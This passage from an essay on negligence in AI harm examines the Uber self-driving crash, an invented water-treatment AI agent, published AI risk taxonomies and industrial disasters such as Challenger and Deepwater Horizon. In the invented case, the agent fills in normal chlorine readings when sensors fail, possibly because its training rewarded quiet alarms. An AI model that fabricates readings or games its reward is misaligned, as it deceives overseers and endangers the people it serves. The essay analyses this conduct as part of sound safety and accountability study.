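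The evidence for the engineers' motive is mixed, though both sides took it for granted. Much of it comes from a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. The employees described managers who wanted to impress the new chief executive with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017, a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They cited safety, saying such manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention.

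The NTSB's report gives only technical reasons and mentions neither the chief executive nor competitors. Uber attributed the one-second delay to false alarms. Uber and Volvo both said that Volvo's braking was incompatible with Uber's system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. The accounts also differ on what Uber disabled. Business Insider reported that the car could not brake hard in an emergency at all, but the NTSB found that, after the delay, it could brake hard within limits if this would prevent a collision.

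The timing of the email makes it plausible that the wish for a smooth ride influenced the engineers, but doesn't prove it. A finding of negligence would not depend on their motive, because an engineer who removes a safeguard for an honest technical reason can still be careless if the remaining safeguards are too weak.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also refused to call the crash an accident, for a different reason. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this crash was "predictable and avoidable". AI safety researchers use "accident" more broadly, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

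### Who was negligent?

Duty and injury are clear. It is harder to determine whether Vasquez, the engineers and Uber each fell below the standard of care, and whether any such failure caused Herzberg's death.

The case against Vasquez is the strongest. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and Uber had told its operators not to use their phones. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had time to react, which is good evidence of causation. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its records showed that she was not using it. She may even have been reckless, if she knew how much the car depended on her.

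It is less clear whether the engineers were negligent. Their software misclassified Herzberg, but that alone does not show carelessness, since even a careful team's experimental software will make mistakes. Their failure to plan for people crossing outside crosswalks is harder to excuse, because Uber's own training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

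Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, but after the crash it found a way to leave the system on. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. A court applying the Hand formula would ask what these changes would have cost before the crash. If Volvo's simulations are roughly right, leaving its braking on would more likely than not have saved Herzberg.

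Even so, it would be hard to blame a particular engineer. One engineer told Business Insider that teams did not always know when another team had disabled a feature. Each team may also have assumed that an attentive operator would catch whatever the software missed.

Uber controlled all of these safeguards. By the time of the crash, it had given one person the work of two and limited the car's ability to brake by itself, and it rarely checked whether the operator was watching the road. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* puts much of the blame on Vasquez but argues that Uber was at fault for putting her in the seat alone. Negligence law allows both judgements, because more than one party can be careless. An employer is also generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so Uber could have owed damages for Vasquez's conduct even if its own precautions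 had been reasonable.

There is good evidence that Uber could have foreseen the danger. Besides catching the 18 operators, it had received a warning from Robbie Miller, a manager in its testing operations. The Information reported that Miller emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He said the software was dangerous and the operators were poorly trained, and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

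Miller also wrote of accidents "nearly every other day". That rate is far higher than the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In most of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting minor damage or cars under manual control. If the recipients understood the warning and carried on anyway, Uber may have been reckless, though they had only five days to act on it.

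The case against Uber for removing the second operator is weakest on causation. The second operator's main task had been to record events on a laptop, so they might have been looking down too. But Vasquez would have found it harder to watch television with a colleague beside her, and the NTSB thought a second operator could spot hazards and remind the driver of her responsibilities. It did not estimate how likely a second operator was to have prevented the crash. Reviewing the camera recordings might also have helped, because if Vasquez often spent a third of a drive looking at her phone, a supervisor watching them would soon have noticed.

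## Where existing AI risk taxonomies put foreseeable, preventable harm

The Uber crash is hard to classify partly because people dispute what happened inside the company. An invented case with fixed facts makes it easier to see how published taxonomies of AI risk handle carelessness.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that runs water treatment plants in several hundred towns. The company planned twelve weeks of safety testing but cut this to four to launch before a competitor, although it could have afforded to wait. In the third week, a tester noticed that when a simulated chlorine sensor failed, the agent sometimes filled in a normal reading and carried on. She emailed her manager and proposed a two-week test with faulty sensors, which would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran it. Months after the launch, a bad software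 update disabled the chlorine sensors in many towns at once. The agent added too little disinfectant, and thousands of people died from contaminated water, although nobody at the company had wanted this to happen.

How much the company was at fault depends on what its manager did with the email. The careless company's manager never opened it, while the reckless company's manager read it, recognised a serious danger and still launched on schedule. In a third case, a careful company kept to its twelve weeks, tested the agent with faulty sensors and fixed what it found, but its agent caused the same disaster through a different defect that no reasonable test would have revealed.

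A taxonomy has a place for negligence only if it separates the careless company from the careful one.

### What the creators expected

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built their taxonomy around accountability. They classified risks by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They adapted the format from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and branch on questions that together cover every way it could happen. Their tree starts from an AI technology that harms a whole society and branches on five yes-or-no questions into six types of risk.

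The tree's first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the risk is "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. A single company built the water agent, so the answer here is yes.

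The next question is whether the creators expected the technology to have a major impact on society. If they did not, the harm is classified as "bigger than expected", the type for a research prototype that escapes from the laboratory. A company that sells to several hundred towns expects a major impact, so the answer is yes again.

Critch and Russell then ask whether the creators expected the technology to pose a substantial risk to society. The careful company did not. Neither did the careless company, because its manager had not opened the email, so both fall under "worse than expected". The reckless company did expect a substantial risk, so the fourth question applies to it, which is whether the creators intended to harm anyone. It did not, so it falls under "willful indifference", which covers creators who allow harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. The last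 question applies only to those who intended harm, and is whether they are states or criminals.

Critch and Russell's tree separates recklessness from carelessness, much as the law does, but it puts careless and careful companies in the same category. They ask what the creators expected and intended without asking what the creators should have expected, which is the central question in negligence.

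Under this tree, a company can move from "willful indifference" to "worse than expected" by learning less about its product. The *Model Penal Code* limits this for people who choose not to find out about a risk, but the tree has no such rule. The tree can also be too harsh. A company that expects a substantial risk, takes every reasonable precaution and goes ahead because the benefits are much larger would count as willfully indifferent. The only remaining question in the tree is whether the company intended harm, while a court would also ask whether the risk was justified.

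It is also unclear whose expectations count. The tester expected trouble, even if her manager did not. In their discussion of willful indifference, Critch and Russell describe companies where some employees detect a risk but can't change the current strategy because it is so profitable. They illustrate this with an imaginary company, X-corp, whose automated product tests have learned to attract users by creating problems that only X-corp can solve. Employees complain that the company has too few checks, but there is never a convenient time to change anything. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can understand the testing system.

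It would be a stretch to call the careless company willfully indifferent, though that reading might allow it. Its manager hadn't read an email, whereas X-corp's managers heard the complaints and kept putting them off.

Some of Critch and Russell's other stories mix carelessness with bad luck, including two that illustrate "bigger than expected". In one, a social media company generates a large collection of artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet. Failing to secure such dangerous material looks careless. In the other, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months with good results, but the chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends receive the same advice and leave their jobs or colleges together. This oversight is much easier to excuse, because the company ran a long trial and the effect appears only among friends.

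Critch and Russell do include care in their remedies. They want professional standards that encourage developers to predict and avoid such outcomes, and they want outsiders to examine AI companies continually, as happens with food and drug companies. In another story, an email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful, and its creators wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. Asking would have been an inexpensive precaution of the kind a court would consider under the Hand formula. The paper contains a good deal about reasonable care, but readers who use only the tree will miss it.

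### Harm that nobody intended

Other taxonomies rely more heavily on intent. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the existing schemes together in *The AI Risk Repository*. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 1,612 risks from 65 documents and labelled most of them with three causal variables. These are the entity whose decision or action causes the risk (a human or an AI system), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). Each variable also has an "other" label for unclear cases.

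A risk counts as intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. By this definition, the careful and careless companies both caused unintentional harm. The reckless company is harder to place because its manager thought that a disaster could happen, but perhaps not that it probably would. The harm was unintentional if "expected" means "thought likely", but intentional if it means "foreseen at all". The second reading gives the manager the same label as a terrorist who poisons the water.

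The other two variables depend on which cause someone picks. The shortened testing would make the disaster "human" and "pre-deployment", while the missing disinfectant would make it "AI" and "post-deployment". Slattery and colleagues labelled each risk as its source presented it, so the result depends on which part of the story the writer stressed.

This policy makes the repository a useful record of what writers on AI risk tend to stress. They presented roughly 11% of the risks as unintended results of human decisions or actions, and about twice that share as unintended results of what AI systems do. Only 4% of the risks were unintended, caused by humans and placed before deployment, the category that would include the shortened testing. Even that 4% doesn't measure negligence, because it includes mistakes that a careful person could have made.

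Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by subject into 24 subdomains. The water disaster could go under "lack of capability or robustness", because the agent was unreliable, or under "competitive dynamics", because the company was racing to launch. "Governance failure" covers regulation and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. None of the 24 is specifically about how carefully a developer behaved.

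*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) makes the simplest use of intent. It classifies omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself had it. Everything else is "unintentional omnicide". If the water disaster had somehow killed nearly everyone, the careful, careless and reckless companies would all have gone into that one category.

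Critch and Tsimerman illustrate unintentional omnicide with a story in which robots gradually take over work and politics, and machines become the main customers in the economy. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. The story is about structural harm and involves no careless developer, but the same category would also have to include a disaster that one manager could have prevented by opening an email.

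Critch and Tsimerman borrow from homicide law, but only for killings that begin with an intent to kill. A footnote cites transferred intent, the doctrine that if an intended murder also kills many other people, all of the deaths count as murder. Homicide law also has categories for killings that nobody intended, which is why prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide after the Uber crash. Critch and Tsimerman didn't need those categories because they were answering people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they deliberately proposed no solutions.

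### What the AI system knew

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define four areas of risk more by the user and the AI system than by the developer. Misuse requires a user who intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake is when it does so unknowingly. Harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

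The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on what it means for an AI system to know something. Shah and colleagues define this broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for its harmful output was "intrinsic", meaning that it lay in the system or its training and the system could in principle have predicted it. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason. In their example of a mistake, an AI system makes a joke about death without having any information that the user is at a funeral, so the reason for the harm is extrinsic.

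Classifying the water disaster would require knowing why the agent filled in the missing readings. The company may have rewarded it during training for keeping plants running without raising alarms, and it may have learned that normal readings kept the alarms quiet. The disaster would then be a case of misalignment, because the reason lies in the training. Or the agent may have sensibly estimated the missing readings from recent ones, with no information that the water had changed, in which case it made a mistake.

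If a hacker had instead got in through a weakness that the cancelled weeks of testing would have exposed, and ordered the agent to stop adding chlorine, the disaster would count as misuse. The company is equally careless in all of these versions, but its disaster falls into three different areas depending on facts about the agent or the hacker.

The disaster would not be structural in any of them, even though competition helped to shorten the testing, because a change in one manager's behaviour would have prevented the deaths.

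Shah and colleagues' "mistakes" category covers mistakes made by AI systems, not by the people who build them, so it leaves out developers' negligence despite its name. They compare an AI system that splits a task into parts and loses important details when it combines the results to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where senior managers did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough. The Challenger analogy would fit the water company's staff much better.

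A court deciding whether a developer was negligent would want to know whether it took the precautions that Shah and colleagues recommend against mistakes. These include keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, having another system check each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages, starting where little can go wrong. Their confidence in ordinary safety engineering may be justified for companies that practise it, but careless companies do not.

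In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, all three companies' disasters would fall under malfunctions, most naturally under "reliability challenges", which include AI systems that fabricate information. Agents make such failures more dangerous, according to the report, because they act on their own and people have less chance to step in.

Elsewhere, the report treats developers' and deployers' conduct as something that makes harm more or less likely. In its discussion of loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, it lists three features of a deployment that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. It warns that deployers may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on access, when these are costly or slow to develop. This discussion describes the company's decision well,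 since a water supply is critical infrastructure, but the category still records only that the agent malfunctioned.

### Organisations that fail

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, names four sources of catastrophe and classifies each by its cause. The closest match for the careless company is organisational risks, which have an accidental cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, the "AI race" has an environmental or structural one, and rogue AIs, which people fail to control, have an internal one.

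Hendrycks and colleagues' summary of organisational risks comes close to describing the water company. They warn that organisations might have a weak safety culture, fail to invest in safety research, or suppress employees' concerns. They write that the Challenger disaster shows how an organisation's "negligence" can kill people even when there is little pressure to compete. They recommend several layers of defence, along with internal and external audits. An auditor who asked to see every warning from the testing team would have found the email.

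However, they also put blameless failures in this category. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. Their examples include chemicals that were used for years before anyone discovered that they damaged the ozone layer, and a hidden weakness that let amateurs beat one of the strongest Go programs. The category would therefore cover a disaster at a careful company as well as one at a careless company.

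There are good practical reasons to group negligent and unforeseeable accidents together as organisational risks. A slow rollout gives an organisation time to discover flaws, whether it missed them through carelessness or could not have known about them. But the category doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular organisation fell short. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while tidying up some code, so that a model they were training to be helpful produced hateful and sexually explicit text all night. One can call this an organisational risk without knowing how likely such an error was or how much effort an automatic check would have taken, but one would need to know both to decide whether it was negligent.

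Hendrycks and colleagues also spread fault across their other categories. Rushing to launch before a competitor falls under the AI race, which covers competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. Recklessness comes up under malicious use, although the hypothetical research team in their example has no malicious aim. Excited about speeding up medical research, the team publishes a model that someone else could use to make a biological weapon. The summary also proposes making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, but as a remedy for malicious use.

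A more recent taxonomy, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), lists organisational failure as a separate route to catastrophe, alongside misalignment, harmful human use and competitive deployment. It doesn't call organisational failures accidental. It says that organisational and competitive failures may arise from unsafe decisions to deploy, fragmented responsibility or poor coordination. This wording fits the careless company better than the careful one, whose organisation worked as it should. But an unsafe decision may still be reasonable, because people may learn of the danger only afterwards.

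### People who do not care

In all these versions of the water disaster, the company would have preferred to avoid it. Katja Grace (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, starts from common definitions that classify a bad outcome by who wanted it. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but it happened because of an error. Grace points out that people may also know about a harm and not care enough about those who will suffer it.

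Grace then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI strategy planner that would make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if everyone goes on buying such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years, and he buys it anyway. When the systems eventually devote the whole future to keeping certain businesses going, the outcome reflects the AI's goals, which suggests misalignment. But Bob chose it knowingly, which sounds more like misuse. For legislators or the people who made the technology, letting Bob decide may have been an accident. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, and that it makes little sense to trace the result to one party's values.

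Bob probably wasn't negligent in the legal sense. The people he harmed will not be born for centuries, and the outcome would have been the same if he alone had refused. The reckless water company is different, because its victims were alive when it launched and its decision alone was enough to cause the disaster. But its manager may have reasoned, as Bob did, that the launch mattered to the company and the danger fell on strangers.

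"Accident" is a poor description of what such a manager did, because he made no error by his own standards, and "misuse" isn't right either, because he didn't want anyone to die. More testing would not have changed his mind, because he already knew enough. Negligence law holds him to the standard of a reasonable person, who gives weight to strangers' safety. If Grace is right that indifference is common, better information about risks will prevent fewer disasters than the word "accident" suggests.

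### Missing, renamed or split

The table shows the main category for each company's disaster, assuming that no hacker was involved.

| Taxonomy | Basis for sorting | Careful company | Careless company | Reckless company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Whether the creators were unified, and what they expected and intended | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Willful indifference |
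| Slattery and colleagues, intent variable | Whether the source presents the outcome as expected | Unintentional | Unintentional | Depends on the meaning of "expected" |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Whether anyone intended to kill, and who | Unintentional, if nearly everyone died | Unintentional, if nearly everyone died | Unintentional, if nearly everyone died |
| Shah and colleagues | Who intended or knew about the harm, and whether one change could have prevented it | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake or misalignment |
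| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunction or wide deployment | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Type of cause | Organisational risk | Organisational risk | Organisational risk |
| Definitions discussed by Grace | Who wanted the outcome | Accident | Accident | Between accident and misuse |

In every row, the careful and careless companies fall into the same category, and in that sense the critics are right that negligence is missing. Critch and Russell do, however, give the reckless company its own type.

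These taxonomies do cover careless developers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them at length under organisational risks, and an analyst who wanted to study negligence could start with that category and remove the cases where no one was at fault. DeepMind's four areas would be a worse starting point because careless companies are spread across at least three of them. The analyst would have to search each one, and nothing in the definitions would identify the negligent cases.

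Not every gap in a taxonomy is a defect. DeepMind's areas are meant to group harms by countermeasure, not by fault. Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number, they note, would cover every case but do neither.

By that standard, the distinction between careful and careless companies matters if they need different remedies. The careful company needed a test that researchers had not yet developed. At the careless company, an employee already knew which test to run, so the remedy was a manager who would read her email or a rule that stopped the launch until somebody did. But some remedies don't require judging fault. If the agent had run ten towns' water for a year before the company sold it to hundreds, far fewer people would have died, however careful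 the company had been.

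## What inquiries into industrial disasters found about prior warnings

At the invented water company, a tester knew which test to run, but nobody ran it. Investigators of real disasters often find someone in her position. Because these investigators can usually question witnesses and read internal email, their reports are among the best evidence of what people in an organisation knew, what acting would have required, and why they didn't act. Four well-documented cases are the losses of the space shuttle Challenger, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the Titan submersible.

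### Challenger

The space shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster failed on January 28 of that year and let hot gas escape. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts, and all seven people aboard died.

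Engineers had objected to the booster joint more than eight years before the Challenger disaster. In 1977 the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, tested a booster case by filling it with water at high pressure. The joint should have closed and squeezed its O-rings, but it opened. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

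On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned into an O-ring in a booster joint, which nobody had expected gas to reach. By the end of 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall center accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, but NASA kept flying the shuttle. In January 1985, four joints had problems after a launch with the joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. That October, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the slow progress of repairs.

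On the evening before Challenger's launch, when forecasts put temperatures in the twenties, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer. NASA managers disputed their data. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves for about half an hour, then recommended launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that they had changed their position at the urging of the Marshall Space Flight Center, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

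Waiting for warmer weather would have been the easiest precaution, and NASA had already delayed the Challenger launch by a day because of crosswinds. A proper repair would have taken longer. A Thiokol engineer thought some of the possible designs would take several years, but he had also suggested thicker shims to tighten the joints in the meantime. The commission described "unrelenting pressure" to keep up with a growing flight schedule. It called the decision to launch flawed but did not rule on whether anyone was legally negligent. The government and Thiokol settled with several of the families, so no trial resolved that question.

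### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was sealing a new well in the Gulf of Mexico so that the rig could move on. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing eleven men, and oil leaked into the Gulf for 87 days. BP ran the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton did the cementing. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana heard the case without a jury and set out who was at fault in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014).

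BP had several reasons to doubt the cement that was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well. A valve near the bottom had given trouble, and some staff worried that the pipe had broken. BP had also fitted only 6 of the devices that keep the pipe centred, although Halliburton's computer model predicted gaps in the cement unless BP used 21. One BP engineer explained in an email why the devices were needed, then added, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". BP knew it had taken a risk with the cement and so had more reason to check it, although Barbier found that the missing devices did not cause the blowout.

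The check, called a cement bond log, uses an instrument lowered into the well to find out where the cement has set. The technicians who would have run it were already on the rig with their equipment. A BP manager estimated that it would take 10 to 12 hours and cost roughly $528,000, while the contractor estimated the cost at under $200,000. Barbier acknowledged that operators do not always run this log, and that neither BP's decision procedure nor its contractors had called for one. He still found that a prudent operator who knew what BP knew would have run it. In his view, BP skipped it mainly to save time and money, and skipping it was a substantial cause of the blowout.

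Under the Hand formula, the case for running the log was strong. Assuming a blowout would cost $10 billion, well below what this one eventually cost BP, the log would be worth running even at the higher price if it lowered the probability of a blowout by more than about 1 in 19,000.

BP had another chance to discover the problem. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for fluid flowing in or pressure building again. Conflicting readings mean that the well has failed the test. The crew got conflicting readings, but Don Vidrine, BP's supervisor on the rig, declared the test a success. About an hour later Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that it could not count as a success. Neither man ordered a new test, although about 36 minutes then remained before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the device on the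 seabed that can shut off a well.

Barbier ruled that this was gross negligence, which he defined as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances required. BP argued that gross negligence meant recklessness, so he applied that standard too and found that BP's conduct met it. His definition of recklessness was broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s because it included people who know facts that would alert a reasonable person to a grave danger but don't appreciate the danger themselves.

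His second, independent reason was that a series of ordinary negligent acts can together amount to gross negligence. He listed eight such acts by BP, including the missing log. By this reasoning, an organisation can be grossly negligent even if no single decision looks outrageous.

Barbier assigned 67% of the blame to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found the other two companies negligent but not reckless. Transocean's crew made its worst mistakes within minutes, in a crisis that BP had largely created, whereas BP had time to consider its choices. Halliburton supplied unstable cement, and Barbier called its conduct over the cement egregious. But he gave it no blame for the instability, because the cement had gone to the wrong place and would have failed even if it had been stable.

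Barbier also thought BP deserved to pay punitive damages. But a precedent of the regional appeals court generally limited them to cases where the misconduct came from company policy or involved an official who made policy, and Vidrine and Hafle were not senior enough to count as such officials. Barbier doubted that the rule made sense here, remarking that pressurised oil and gas presumably behave the same way regardless of who misreads the test.

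*Judge: BP Acted with "Gross Negligence" in Gulf Oil Spill* (Breslow, 2014) reported that the ruling could expose the company to fines of up to $18 billion. BP asked for changes to the findings or a new trial, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) noted that it had refused the request. BP later agreed to a civil penalty of $5.5 billion. In 2012 it had already agreed to plead guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter under an old maritime statute that requires only ordinary negligence.

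### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

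The majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration about the result. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether the plane could be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

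Warnings also came after the plane entered service. On the night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, but left important details out of its report. After the crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

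Boeing eventually made MCAS compare the two sensors already on the plane. It had been most anxious to avoid the cost of pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX needed simulator training, so its staff had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed regulators to the software's record in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

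The courts said little about whether Boeing's engineers had been careful. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, based on what two of its pilots had concealed from the FAA. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request. In the lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted that its plane had been unsafe and that it owed the families compensation, so the courts did not have to decide whether it had been careful.

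### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing five people, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The US Coast Guard's board of investigation reported in August 2025 that the disaster was preventable.

In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed safety problems in an inspection report and pressed for tests of the hull. The company dismissed him. Two months later, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter urging OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, to let an independent body check the design against established standards, a process called classification. OceanGate maintained that classification was too slow for a new kind of vessel. In July 2022, people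 aboard the company's submersible, Titan, heard a loud bang as it surfaced. Sensors showed that the hull behaved differently from then on, but OceanGate continued to dive.

Classification would have taken time and money, and the hull might not have passed. Studying the readings after the bang would have taken much less of both, because OceanGate had already recorded them. The Coast Guard's board found that the company had threatened to fire staff to keep them quiet, and had presented its dives as research to escape closer regulation. The board concluded that Rush had been negligent, and said it would have recommended referring the case to federal prosecutors if he had lived.

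Rush was willing to dive in Titan himself, so he probably thought it was safe. That might help defend him against a charge of recklessness, but not against a claim of negligence, just as the farmer's good intentions did not help him when his hayrick caught fire.

### How warnings lose their force

These cases fit the account that the British sociologist Barry Turner drew from accident inquiries in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions that match them. In what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs pile up. People overlook or misread them because the facts are scattered between departments, or because complaints come from outsiders whom nobody takes seriously. A final event, often minor, then exposes the danger, and everyone revises their beliefs. Challenger's incubation period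 lasted from the 1977 test to the launch, and the problem is to explain why nobody ended it sooner.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA and called the process the normalisation of deviance. NASA and Thiokol first expected no damage to the O-rings. When a ring came back burned, engineers analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next burn against the damage they had already accepted. At one stage they predicted a burn of at most 0.090 inches, and they had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared this process to Russian roulette, since each safe return seemed to justify lowering the standard a little further.

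A few safe flights are weak evidence that a fault is harmless. Before the Challenger disaster, seven shuttle flights had heat damage to their booster joints, and every crew returned safely. If each of those flights had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of all seven returning safely would still have been 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The commission found that NASA had minimised the problem in briefings and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a customer, but Vaughan argued that most of the people involved were following the rules and sincerely thought the risk acceptable. If she is right, they were not reckless in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense. They could still have been negligent, because the objections from Thiokol's engineers are evidence that a reasonable engineer with the same data could have seen the danger.

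Other warnings never reached the person who could act on them. NASA placed conditions on launches after serious ring damage in 1985, and the booster manager at Marshall waived them six times in a row. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the conditions or the waivers. An 18-page analysis of the rings was cut to one page before it reached the top review, and that page did not mention temperature. According to the Presidential Commission, a 1983 rule change had also ended the requirement to report safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. NASA's knowledge was therefore divided among many people, and courts face the same difficulty when they decide whose knowledge counts as a company's.

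Some of the procedures had become a formality. In December 1985, an official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted old problems closed, so Thiokol asked NASA to close the file on O-ring damage, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had drafted the request, why he would close an unsolved problem, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, so nobody reading the records could tell it was unsolved, and it did not come up in the final reviews. NASA's managers later called the entry an error.

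### What Kroll and colleagues conclude for AI

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating these failures. They argue that the hazards were well known but that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. They reject the idea that disasters are mostly freak events in unpredictable systems. They draw six lessons from past disasters and match each to current practice in AI.

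| Lesson | Past examples | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the lost submarine USS *Scorpion* | Talk of an "AI race"; trial versions become infrastructure |
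| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms or send it to lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity failures | Filters and model certificates take the place of oversight of the whole system |
| Passing on responsibility | The Uber crash, Air France flight 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes the blame, and providers disclaim later harm |

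The evidence for the last column is weaker than for the middle one. Kroll and colleagues chose examples to illustrate each lesson and did not count how often AI companies behave this way. Two of their examples also differ in kind. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. If she is right, people at the company knew about the hazard and did not act.

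The second example is an algorithm that picked out American patients who needed extra care by predicting how much they would cost to treat. Black patients spend less on care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. Nobody ignored a warning, so whether the developers were negligent depends on whether a reasonable team would have checked the measure for bias.

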